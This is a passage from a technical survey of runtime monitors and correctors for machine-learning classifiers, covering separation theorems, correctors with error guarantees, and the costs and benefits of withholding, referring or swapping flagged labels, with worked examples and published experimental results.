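The result depends on how the data are spread. If most points lie close together, a plane placed to cut off one of them will cut off others too. The 2018 theorems therefore require that no region of tiny volume has a large share of the probability. They relax the original assumption that all points come independently from the same simple distribution, but the data must still vary in many directions.

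Real data vary in fewer directions than there are activations. Gorban and colleagues tested 13,233 photographs of faces, each described by 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 combinations that held most of the variation. The photographs were then about as separable as points spread evenly over a sphere in 14 to 27 dimensions. When the plane meant to separate a photograph from the others was placed 80% of the way out to it, 31% of photographs still had at least one other on their side, but at 99% only ten photographs did.

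A plane that separates one recorded mistake from the other data may still miss new mistakes. If points are spread evenly through the 50-dimensional ball, a new error has at most a four-in-a-trillion chance of falling beyond the plane, as does any other new point. A corrector built for such data would fix the recorded mistake and almost nothing else. A corrector can help with new mistakes only if they resemble old ones, in which case the data aren't evenly spread.

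Separating a whole group of errors from a group of right decisions requires further assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, notes that the single-point theorems don't apply directly to two real datasets. Zhang proves a result for two classes of object, such as cats and dogs, that requires their averages to differ, their total variance to stay limited as the number of dimensions grows, and the separating plane's direction to meet a technical condition. The averages for right and wrong "cat" decisions may not differ enough to be useful, because their activations are often alike.

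### Removing false pedestrians

In 2016, Gorban and colleagues experimented with a network that detects pedestrians in video. They recorded its false detections, with 4,096 activations for each, and built correctors that removed any detection the correctors flagged.

In one pedestrian-detection test, a plane that ignored how the activations vary removed one false detection but also rejected an average of 2.1% of 114,000 genuine pedestrians. Fisher's discriminant, which accounts for this variation, removed single errors without rejecting any pedestrians. It could also separate 25 errors at once from the same pedestrians, but only when it used more than 87 combinations of activations; 50 were not enough.

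Results on new videos were mixed. These correctors were also planes, but a slower, iterative method called a support vector machine chose their weights.

| Video | False detections removed | Genuine detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INRIA | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| ETH Linthescher | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

On the second video, the corrector discarded 13 correct detections of pedestrians for every false detection it removed, which would be a bad trade in a car. Gorban and colleagues trained a new corrector on false detections from each video, so the table mostly measures how well a corrector removes mistakes it was trained on. On a third video, from Nottingham, correctors built with Fisher's discriminant removed considerably more false detections than they had been trained on, which is some evidence that they generalise.

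### A corrector with guaranteed error rates

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, developed a corrector that doesn't depend on high dimension or a particular distribution. It withholds doubtful answers and doesn't replace them. A developer builds it in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a calibration set, which is labelled data that played no part in its training, and group the results by predicted class.
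2. Turn each example's activations into a single score, using a separate formula (a "projection") for each predicted class. Higher scores should indicate right answers.
3. Choose the share of recorded errors to catch, called Δ, and set the threshold at the score that catches this share.
4. During use, withhold any prediction whose score is at or below the threshold for its class.

For example, suppose five wrong "cat" decisions in the calibration set score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. With Δ = 0.8, the threshold is 5, so the monitor withholds four of the five. If ten right "cat" decisions score 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 12, it also withholds one of them. The monitor would withhold a new "cat" decision that scores 4.5 and keep one that scores 7.

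A monitor that catches 80% of recorded errors may not catch 80% of future ones, because the recorded errors might be unrepresentative. Tyukin and colleagues account for this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between two curves. One curve shows the share of recorded errors at or below each score, and the other shows the same share for all possible errors. With m independent recorded errors, the probability that the curves differ anywhere by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), whatever the distribution of scores.

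If the curves stay within ε of each other, the threshold catches at least Δ − ε of future errors. Multiplying by the probability that they do gives the first guarantee:

probability of withholding a wrong answer ≥ (Δ − ε) × (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))

This holds for any ε between 0 and 1, so the developer can use the value that gives the highest result. The calculation needs only Δ and the number of recorded errors.

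The second guarantee covers right answers. If a share r of k recorded right answers is at or below the threshold, then

probability of keeping a right answer ≥ 1 − (r + ε + 2e^(−2kε²))

Both guarantees apply separately to each predicted class, and the number of recorded errors makes a large difference. In the pottery experiment described below, one class had 45 recorded errors and a Δ of 0.778. The best ε is about 0.205, which gives

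(0.778 − 0.205) × (1 − 0.046) ≈ 0.547

The monitor is therefore guaranteed to miss at most about 45% of future errors (Tyukin and colleagues print 0.46), although its threshold is meant to miss only 22% of the recorded ones. For another class, with 1,562 recorded errors and a Δ of 0.962, the best ε is about 0.045. The monitor is then guaranteed to miss at most about 9% of future errors, with a threshold meant to miss 4% of the recorded ones.

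Tyukin and colleagues suggest that dozens or hundreds of labelled errors are enough for useful bounds, but dozens give a weak bound. A threshold that caught 95% of 45 recorded errors would be guaranteed to catch only about 71% of new ones. The bound is loose partly because the inequality covers the entire curve, while the monitor uses only one point on it. Conformal risk control, covered in a later section, can set tighter limits.

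### Testing the guarantee on Roman pottery

Tyukin and colleagues tried the corrector on a network that identifies five forms of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces. The task is hard, and the published tables imply that the network got about 374 of 887 test images (42%) right. They used Fisher's discriminant to turn 14 combinations of the network's activations into a score for each predicted form.

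The corrector withheld 730 answers and gave 157, of which 108 (69%) were right. It caught about 90% of the errors, while withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 82%. It also withheld about 266 right answers, or 71% of all the right answers the network produced.

The table compares the bound with the share of errors that got through. The forms have catalogue numbers, and the approximate counts are calculated from published percentages.

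| Predicted form | Recorded errors | Limit on errors let through | Errors let through in the test | Answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dr27 | 288 | 19% | 9 of about 75 (12%) | 160 of 207 |
| Dr33 | 53 | 43% | 5 of about 16 (31%) | 15 of 31 |
| Dr35 | 64 | 39% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 8 of 28 |
| Dr37 | 1,562 | 9% | 17 of about 395 (4%) | 537 of 569 |
| Dr38 | 45 | 46% | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 52 |

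The network labelled 569 images Dr37, although only 182 showed that form, and most of the corrector's benefit came from withholding these labels. The corrector kept only 15 of the roughly 174 correct Dr37 labels. This is about 9%, below the 14% minimum that the second guarantee gives when calculated from the published calibration counts.

For Dr35 and Dr38, the corrector let through more errors than the bound allows. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors, 12 for Dr35 and 15 for Dr38. Chance is a reasonable explanation for Dr35, where seven or more of the 12 errors would get through about 14% of the time if the true rate were exactly 39%. It is less convincing for Dr38, where 11 or more of the 15 errors would get through only about 3% of the time at the permitted rate.

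The experiment also broke the theorem's assumption that the projection does not depend on the data that set the threshold. Tyukin and colleagues fitted the projection to those same data because they had so few labelled images. They acknowledge this, and chose Fisher's discriminant partly to reduce the effect. A projection fitted to 45 errors will usually separate those errors better than new ones, so the threshold may look safer than it is. Using half the errors to fit the projection and the other half to set the threshold would satisfy the theorem, but with 22 errors the limit would rise from about 45% to 53%.

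The published thresholds also don't match the results. At the stated Δ for Dr38, the corrector should have let through no more than 10 of the 45 recorded errors, but the calibration table lists 18. The experiment shows that a corrector can make a poor classifier's answers more accurate by giving far fewer of them, but it isn't a clean test of the guarantee.

A journal version, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), adds upper and lower bounds on the corrected system's error rate. The bounds also cover cases where some classes become more or less common during use.

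### Restoring a class that the classifier never learned

Correctors can also replace labels. In *Error Correction in Multiclass Image Classification of Facial Emotion on Unbalanced Samples*, Lebedev, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2025) trained a network to recognise six of seven emotions in photographs of faces, then used a corrector to add the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out each emotion in turn.

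The corrector was a set of decision trees that took activations from several stages of the network as input. It was trained on 3,835 labelled faces not used to train the network, including faces with the missing emotion. During use, it either kept the network's label or replaced it with the missing emotion. Each corrector has only one possible replacement label, which avoids the usual difficulty of choosing one.

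Lebedev and colleagues measured the corrector's side effects for each emotion. Retention is the share of the network's right answers that stay right after correction, and Harm is the share that the corrector makes wrong, so the two add up to 1. They also measured Gain, the share of wrong answers that the corrector fixes.

| Emotion left out | Recognised with corrector | Recognised after training on all seven | Highest Harm to another emotion |
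| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 77% | 90% | 12.4% (sadness) |
| Neutral | 59% | 90% | 11.9% (sadness) |
| Surprise | 51% | 78% | 10.2% (fear) |
| Disgust | 48% | 74% | 2.3% (fear) |
| Fear | 24% | 43% | 0.5% (anger) |
| Sadness | 24% | 78% | 4.3% (neutral) |
| Anger | 20% | 67% | 2.3% (fear) |

Every corrector recovered part of the missing class, and most did little damage. Training the network on all seven emotions always worked better, and for sadness and anger it recognised more than three times as many faces. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that correction is generally less effective than full retraining but needs much less computation.

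A corrector can have low Harm and still make many wrong replacements. The disgust corrector repaired the labels of 106 of 220 disgusted faces in the test set. Based on the published false-positive rate, it also labelled about 105 other faces as disgusted. Harm stayed low because the network had already misclassified most of those faces, so the corrector replaced one wrong label with another.

*DIALER* (2026) describes a way to handle several kinds of confusion at once in a video classifier. Before deployment, the system runs the classifier on labelled data, groups examples with similar activations and looks for common confusions within each group. For each confusion, it prepares a small adjustment to the activations. The unchanged classifier then processes the adjusted activations and may produce a different label. Training includes examples aimed at preserving correct labels. Another approach,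 covered in a later section, turns recorded mistakes into explicit rules for replacing labels.

### Learning from a user's corrections

Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices*, built a system for phones that learns from users' corrections. A network turns each photograph into a list of activations, and the system stores three typical lists, called prototypes, for each class. A new photograph gets the label of the closest prototype. If the system labels a photograph of soup "curry" and the user corrects it, the system stores that photograph's activations as another soup prototype. Similar photographs will then tend to get the label "soup".

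The network's weights don't change, but this isn't strictly a runtime monitor, because the user notices the error and supplies the right label. A new prototype can also change the label of any later photograph close to it, including one the system would have classified correctly.

On Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, the system had an accuracy of 90.6% before any corrections. The table rescales the results to 1,000 photographs, of which the system initially classified 906 correctly and 94 incorrectly.

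| Labelled examples per dish | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 91 | 7.9 |

Damage increased with the number of examples but remained much smaller than the number of repairs. The repair figures may be somewhat too high. Users label some of the misclassified photographs, but Paramonov and colleagues define the score over all of them. Any labelled photograph that remained in the test would count as a repair because it would match its own prototype exactly.

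A correction spreads to other photographs only if the network gives similar activations to photographs of the same dish. Paramonov and colleagues trained the system's small network to imitate a version of the larger DINOv2 model that they had adapted to food. One example per dish then repaired 51.1% of errors, compared with only 0.6% when they trained the small network on food photographs without this imitation step.

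### When corrections accumulate

When the phone's memory is full, Paramonov and colleagues' system deletes a prototype, such as the least recently used one, to make room for new ones. They don't report how this affects accuracy.

The system in *OCRR* (Grassi, 2026) classifies customers' questions to a bank by comparing them with stored examples. It started with 67 categories and learned ten new ones from corrections.

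| Memory | Accuracy on new categories | Accuracy on original categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | 89% | 95% |
| 500 examples, random sample kept | 73% | 84% |
| 500 examples, oldest deleted first | 98% | 6% |

Deleting the oldest examples removed nearly all the system's information about the original categories. Storing corrections still worked better than adjusting weights after each one. A language model fine-tuned with LoRA reached 77% accuracy on the new categories, but its accuracy on the original ones fell to 11%. Grassi notes that mixing old examples into the fine-tuning might reduce this loss.

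Correctors accumulate, and each one adds computation and possible false alarms. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) proposes merging them into the classifier. The classifier and its correctors together label randomly generated examples, and a copy of the classifier without correctors trains on those labels until it gives the same answers. This removes the need to keep every corrector, but like other retraining it can cause negative flips, which are new errors on inputs that were previously classified correctly.

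## Which corrective actions can a flag trigger, and when does each one pay?

The same monitor can improve a system or make it worse, depending on what its flags trigger. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 inputs and gets 800 of them wrong. Its monitor flags 60% of the errors (480) and 2% of the correct labels (184), so its flag precision is 480 out of 664, or about 72%.

The table lists the actions such a monitor could trigger, from the least intrusive to the most.

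| Action | Information the monitor needs | Who bears the cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the flag | That the answer may be wrong | Whoever reviews the log |
| Show an alarm beside the answer | The same, in time for the user to act | The user, who checks a right answer |
| Suppression | Also how bad no answer is compared with a wrong one | The user, who loses a right answer |
| Referral to a person or second model | Also that the other judge does better on such cases | The reviewer, and the user who waits |
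| Fallback | Also that a safe alternative is available now | The user, who gets a slower or simpler service |
| Repair of the input and a second run | What is wrong with the input and how to undo it | The user, who waits and may get a wrong label |
| Change to internal activations | Which activations to change, and how | The user, who may get a wrong label |
| Label swap | Which other label is right | The user, who always gets a wrong label |

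### Logging, alarms and withheld answers

A log entry doesn't help the current user, but it can help developers fix the system later. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, found that tools detect and report problems largely automatically, but the response still depends heavily on people.

Showing an alarm beside an answer doesn't lower the 8% error rate unless someone acts on the alarm. A user who checks every flagged answer makes 664 checks, and 184 of them are unnecessary. If the user corrects every error they find, 320 errors remain.

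Suppression removes the flagged answers. The system then gives 9,336 answers, of which 320 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 8% to about 3.4%. The number of right answers also falls, from 9,200 to 9,016, because suppression removes some right answers and doesn't correct any wrong ones.

Dario and colleagues use three measures for this tradeoff, each a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share where the classifier is wrong and the monitor catches the error (4.8% here), the residual hazard is the share where the monitor misses the error (3.2%), and the availability cost is the share where the classifier is right but the monitor rejects its answer (1.8%). Users go without an answer on 6.6% of inputs, which is more than the availability cost because it includes the errors the monitor catches.

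### Handing the case to someone or something else

Referring flagged inputs to a person or a second model can add right answers as well as remove wrong ones. The classifier is right on only 184 of the 664 flagged inputs, or 28%. A person who is right on 95% of them would supply about 631 right answers, and a second model that is right on 60% would supply about 398. The second model only has to beat 28% on the flagged inputs, even if it is no better than the classifier overall. However, inputs that confuse one model often confuse others too.

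Reviewers' time may limit how many cases the monitor can refer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to stay within that limit by ranking predictions by confidence and rejecting a fixed share from the bottom. If reviewers can handle 300 cases in every 10,000, the monitor sends them the 300 with the lowest confidence.

A fallback suits systems that must act even when a monitor flags the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a learned controller paired with a simpler safety controller. Switching logic calculates which states the system could reach in the next few moments and hands control to the safety controller if any of them are unsafe.

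The system must be able to carry out the fallback when the monitor raises a flag. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug when something enters its path. The robot can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Stopping safely also doesn't finish the task, so the system needs a way to decide whether to continue, ask for help or give up. A fallback that relies on the same camera as the classifier can fail for the same reason.

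### Repairing the input

Some monitors clean or replace a suspicious input and then get a new answer. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018) describes a version long used in ordinary software, in which programs alter an unusual input until it resembles typical ones, and treats refusing the input as the extreme case. The method assumes that the result for the altered input is also acceptable for the original.

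*Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for image classifiers called InputReflector. An auxiliary network measures how far a new image is from the nearest training image. If the distance is small, the system keeps the classifier's answer. If it is very large, the system raises an alarm, because the image probably shows something foreign to the task. If it is in between, the image is probably a blurred, brightened or otherwise altered version of a familiar kind of image, so a second auxiliary network finds the most similar training image and the system swaps in that image's label without running the classifier again.

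InputReflector recognised 77% of the altered images and gave the right label for 77.5% of those. Accuracy on a mixture of normal and altered images rose from 50% to 85%, about the same gain as from retraining the classifier on blurred images. But Xiao and colleagues had altered each test image just enough to make the classifier fail, so it mislabelled nearly all the altered images and left few correct labels that a correction could make wrong. In ordinary use, a monitor would also receive many altered images that the classifier labels correctly.

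Other methods clean the image and run the classifier again. They often use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The method adds some noise to the corrupted image, and the diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the corruption. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruption. The table gives the share classified correctly, with 500 images for each kind of corruption.

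| Corruption | No repair | DiffPure | DDA | SteeringTTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Average of all 15 kinds | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

DDA and SteeringTTA helped greatly with noise, but all three methods made fog worse. Even a method that helps on average can make individual images harder to classify. In one example, the classifier labelled a frost-covered photograph of a fire salamander as a garden spider, but still ranked the salamander among its five most likely labels. After DDA cleaned the image, the frost pattern was stronger, the classifier labelled it "spider web", and the salamander dropped out of the top 25.

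SteeringTTA reduces this risk by averaging the class probabilities for the original and cleaned images. Yu and colleagues cleaned every test image, but a monitor could reduce the risk further by cleaning only flagged images, which would also save time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that diffusion-based cleaning adds delay and may alter content that matters for the task.

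### Changing the network's internal activations

The system can also alter the classifier's activations instead of the input. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) describes small added modules that move the activations of a corrupted image back towards those of a clean one. The modules learn from pairs of clean and deliberately corrupted images. If no clean images are available, the developer further corrupts already corrupted images and trains the modules to reverse the added corruption. At deployment, the modules then partly reverse the original corruption as well.

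Such a change fits the definition of a runtime monitor only if it happens in a separate run, so that the original answer stays available and other inputs are unaffected.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, keep the two runs apart with gates. Their method needs a written rule about the network's output. One of their rules concerns a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not be the top-scoring advice. The method has three steps:

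1. A verification program divides the inputs covered by the rule into regions and finds those where it cannot prove that the network obeys.
2. For each of these regions, the method makes a copy of the network and fixes the outputs of a few neurons at new values, until the program can prove that the copy obeys the rule there.
3. During use, a gate sends an input from such a region to its copy, and every other input to the original network.

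Across 36 collision-avoidance tasks, the repair succeeded for 98.5% of the regions and changed about three of each network's 300 neurons. The system can raise an alarm for inputs from the remaining regions. When the original advice already obeyed the rule, the repaired system gave the same advice 97.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues had no true labels for these inputs, so the repair may have replaced correct advice with wrong advice in some of the other 2.5%. Advice that obeys the rule can also be wrong.

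The gate is essential in larger networks. Dong and colleagues repaired image classifiers in the same way around selected images, then ran the repaired copies on all the test images. On average, the copies of the largest handwritten-digit network kept only 66% of the original's accuracy.

### When replacing labels raises accuracy

In the worked example, a label swap replaces all 664 flagged labels. The 184 false alarms become errors, so the result depends on how many of the 480 flagged errors receive the right label.

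| Flagged errors given the right label | Repairs | Damage | Change in right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 120 | 184 | −64 |
| Half | 240 | 184 | +56 |

The general condition follows from the same count. Let p be the flag precision and a the share of flagged errors that receive the right label. Out of F flags, pF are on wrong answers, and the swap repairs a share a of those, which makes paF repairs. The other (1 − p)F flags are on right answers, and the swap damages all of them. Swapping raises accuracy only if

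p × a > 1 − p

With p at 0.72, a has to exceed about 0.38. In terms of flag precision, a swap needs p > 1 / (1 + a).

| Share of flagged errors given the right label | Flag precision needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (any two-class problem) | Above 50% |
| 50% | Above 67% |
| 25% | Above 80% |
| 10% | Above 91% |
| 0.1% (a random guess among 999 other classes) | Above 99.9% |

Swapping every flagged label cannot raise accuracy if half or more of the flags are false alarms. Only about 35% of the flags from Gogulapati's entropy monitor marked real errors, so swapping them all would have corrected at most 534 errors and introduced 984. For the traffic-sign monitor that checked on/off patterns, the figure was 55%, so swapping would raise accuracy only if the replacement label were right for more than 83% of the errors it flagged.

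A stricter threshold can make swapping labels worthwhile. Suppose that 180 of the 200 most suspicious predictions in the worked example are wrong. If the monitor swaps only those 200 labels and picks the right replacement for a quarter of the errors, it fixes 45 predictions and replaces 20 correct labels with wrong ones. The remaining 464 flags can still trigger an alarm or a referral.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes this kind of split for a monitor that watches AI agents rather than classifiers. At a strict threshold, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failed runs but raised no false alarms, which suits an automatic reset. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failed runs and 86.4% of its flags were correct, which suits an alert to a human operator. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether a reset would have rescued a run.

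The condition is less demanding for actions that can return the original label. A second run on a cleaned image, for example, may give the same answer as before. If d is the share of false alarms whose label changes, the action helps when

p × a > (1 − p) × d

A label swap changes every flagged answer, including the correct ones, so it always has d = 1. Suppose a second run gives the right label for a quarter of the flagged errors and changes only one in ten of the flagged correct answers. It then repairs 120 errors and introduces about 18, whereas a swap with the same repair rate introduces 184.

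### When withholding pays: Chow's rule

Accuracy can't settle whether to withhold an answer, because a missing answer is neither right nor wrong. The developer has to give it a cost. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and a withheld answer c. If m is the probability of the most likely class, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − m. Withholding is at least as good when c is no more than this, so the rule is:

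withhold the answer if m ≤ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a withheld answer is a fifth as bad as a wrong one, c is 0.2 and the system should answer only when m is above 0.8. It would withhold a "cat" with a probability of 0.67, but it would give that answer if c were 0.4, because the threshold would then be 0.6. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clearly above the threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

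With two classes, the rule can withhold an answer only if c is below 0.5, because a random guess has an expected cost of 0.5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost c vary between inputs in its version of the rule.

Withholding all the flagged answers is better than giving them all if c is less than the flag precision. In the worked example, a withheld answer must therefore be less than 72% as bad as a wrong one. But that precision is an average, and some of the flagged predictions may have only a 30% chance of being wrong. If c is 0.5, withholding all 664 answers is better than giving them all, but giving those lower-risk answers and withholding the rest is better still.

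Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate, and softmax values often aren't. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time when its largest softmax value is 0.9. With c at 0.2, the rule accepts these answers, although their expected cost of 0.25 is higher than c. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against using the rule with estimated scores. They prefer to set the threshold using the costs and the rates of correct flags and false alarms on labelled data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, which helps if the scores are more reliable for some classes than for others.

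### When some errors are worse than others

Chow's rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the more general expected-cost rule, which gives each combination of answer and true class its own cost. For each possible answer, the system multiplies the probability of each true class by the cost of giving that answer when that class is the true one, and adds up the results:

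expected cost of answer i = sum over all classes j of P(j) × cost(i, j)

It then gives the answer with the lowest total, which isn't always the most probable one. Elkan's example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment.

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Gain $20 | Lose $20 |
| Approve | Lose the whole amount | Gain 2% of the amount |

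Suppose a $1,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$31 on average, and refusing it is worth 0.05 × $20 − 0.95 × $20 = −$18. The bank should treat the payment as fraud even though it is 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $100 payment with the same probability, approving is worth about −$3, which is better than refusing, so the bank should approve it.

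The same calculation applies to other actions. Suppose the bank can phone the cardholder for $5 and the call always reveals whether the payment is fraudulent. The bank then approves the legitimate payments and refuses the fraudulent ones. For the $1,000 payment, calling is worth 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $20 − $5 = $15, which is better than approving or refusing immediately.

The costs must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a widely used set of costs for loan decisions that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank has the same money after turning away either customer, so those two costs should be equal. If users are equally inconvenienced each time an answer is suppressed, a developer makes the same mistake by assigning a cost to removing the 184 right answers but not the 480 wrong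 ones.

The condition for swapping labels also changes when some errors do more harm than others. In the worked example, if swapping repairs a quarter of the flagged errors, it fixes 120 errors and makes 184 correct answers wrong. The swap is still worthwhile if the average repair prevents more than about 1.5 times the harm that the average new error causes, provided that the 360 errors that receive another wrong label become no worse.

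### Why a swap needs information that the classifier lacked or misused

For a single prediction, p is the probability that the label is wrong, and p × a is the probability that the replacement is right. A swap therefore improves accuracy only if the replacement is more likely to be right than the original label. In the photograph example, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, replacing "cat" with "dog" lowers the chance of a right answer from 67% to 24%. Withholding the answer could still be worthwhile, because Chow's rule depends only on the chance of an error, which is 33% here.

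Accuracy improves only if the monitor has a reason to change the classifier's ranking. For example, the classifier may have misused the information in its input. Suppose it labels 100 similar photographs "cat", but in labelled records, 70 of every 100 such photographs are of dogs and the other 30 are of cats. Changing all 100 labels to "dog" would correct 70 and make 30 wrong.

The information may also be missing. Suppose 100 photographs are so blurred that nothing in them separates cats from dogs, and 67 are of cats. Labelling them all "cat" causes 33 errors, and no rule that uses only the photographs can be expected to do better. A sharper photograph, another sensor or a person who knows the animal could supply the missing information. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* mentions Lens, a method that adapts the camera's settings to the scene before taking the picture.

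In *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. They define the Bayes gap as the difference between the classifier's probabilities and the best possible ones, which are the true class probabilities given everything the system observes. For common measures of prediction error, including cross-entropy and squared error, a correction calculated from the same observations can remove only the error that comes from this gap. If there is no gap, no such correction helps on average, even if the classifier is often wrong.

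A classifier that makes many errors may offer little to correct. One example is a heart-diagnosis model that was trained on twelve ECG leads and now receives only a few. Some of its new errors arise because it handles the remaining leads badly, and a corrector can reduce those. Others arise because different diagnoses look the same on those leads, so a corrector can't tell them apart either. In controlled experiments, the benefit of correction depended on how much of the error a corrector could reduce, not on the overall error.

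A classifier may also lack information about the consequences of errors. The bank refuses the $1,000 payment because of the amount at stake, which the classifier's probabilities don't account for, and it does so without learning anything new about whether the payment is fraudulent.

GUARD, a method by Pham Cong and colleagues, proposes a correction and then decides separately whether to apply it. It first finds labelled examples similar to the new input and blends their labels with the classifier's probabilities to produce the proposed correction. A small model then compares this with the original output and scores how likely the correction is to improve on it. If the score is too low, GUARD keeps the original output.

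## How does a monitor choose a replacement label, and how often is it right?

A monitor such as GUARD, from Pham Cong and colleagues, must choose a replacement label before it determines whether to apply it. With more than two classes, there are several candidates.

Researchers have tried several ways to choose a replacement label. SelfChecker looks for the right label in the network's earlier layers. Error detection and correction rules use other classifiers and a record of past mistakes. The superclass flip moves a label to the opposite group of classes, such as from malignant to benign.

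### SelfChecker: labels from earlier layers

A network sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its calculation and then changes it to a wrong one. Kaya and colleagues reported this in 2019, and Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues built SelfChecker to use it (*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, 2021). In their example, a network with three convolutional layers labels a handwritten 6 as "1". The activations in the first convolutional layer look most like those of a 1, but in the other two they look most like those of a 6.

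To make this comparison, SelfChecker needs to know which activations are typical of each class in each layer. It runs the training images through the network and applies kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves. For m recorded values x₁ to xₘ, the density at a new value x is

density(x) = (1 / mh) × sum of K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is the bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which gave 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for three cats and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for three dogs. A new photograph gives 0.65. With h = 0.1, the density is about 2.4 for dog and 0.06 for cat, so this layer's inferred class is "dog". Real layers have many neurons, so SelfChecker averages neighbouring values in convolutional layers and drops neurons that barely vary.

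SelfChecker selects which layers to use because some are misleading. For each label, it tries every combination of layers on a labelled validation set and keeps the one that detects errors best. During use, it provisionally flags a prediction if at least half of the selected layers infer a different class.

SelfChecker then scores every class as a possible answer. Each class has its own set of layers and a weight, which is high if the class often turned out to be the true one in similar cases and its layers recognised it reliably. For example, suppose that the validation set contains 50 provisionally flagged "cat" predictions, of which 30 show dogs, 10 show rabbits and 10 really show cats. If the dog layers recognise 80% of those dogs, the weight for dog is 30/40 × 0.8 = 0.6, where 40 is the number of errors. A new photograph might then get these scores:

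| Candidate | Weight | Share of its layers that infer it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 0.40 |
| Cat | 0.18 | 1 of 2 | 0.09 |
| Rabbit | 0.15 | 1 of 2 | 0.075 |

Dog has the highest score, so SelfChecker flags "cat" and proposes "dog". If cat had scored highest, SelfChecker would have cancelled the flag. SelfChecker also raises a flag when most of the selected layers agree with the network but a similar calculation favours another class.

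Xiao and colleagues tested this second check with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. Adding the check cut SelfChecker's false alarms from 323 to 91 and its correct flags from 402 to 376, so the share of flags that were correct rose from 55% to 81%.

### How often SelfChecker's labels are right

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and dataset. On average, it flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. ConfidNet, the small network that estimates confidence, flagged 54.30% of wrong predictions and raised more false alarms.

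The replacement labels performed much worse. Using them raised accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on datasets with ten classes but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many flagged errors received the right label, but their other results allow an estimate. ResNet-20's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 92.74% to 92.80%, a net gain of 6 correct predictions in 10,000. SelfChecker flags a prediction only when it has a different label to replace it with, so it is reasonable to assume that every flag led to a swap. In that case, all 91 false alarms turned correct predictions into errors, and SelfChecker must have fixed about 97 of the 376 errors it flagged (26%) for a net gain of 6.

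The table repeats this calculation for all ten combinations. The last column uses the break-even condition from the previous section to give the share of flagged errors that SelfChecker has to repair before swapping labels raises accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Errors flagged | False alarms | Change in right answers | Estimated share repaired | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
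| MNIST, ConvNet | 40 | 23 | +1 | 60% | 58% |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 84 | 31 | +34 | 77% | 37% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 327 | 47 | +21 | 21% | 14% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 293 | 81 | +3 | 29% | 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 376 | 91 | +6 | 26% | 24% |
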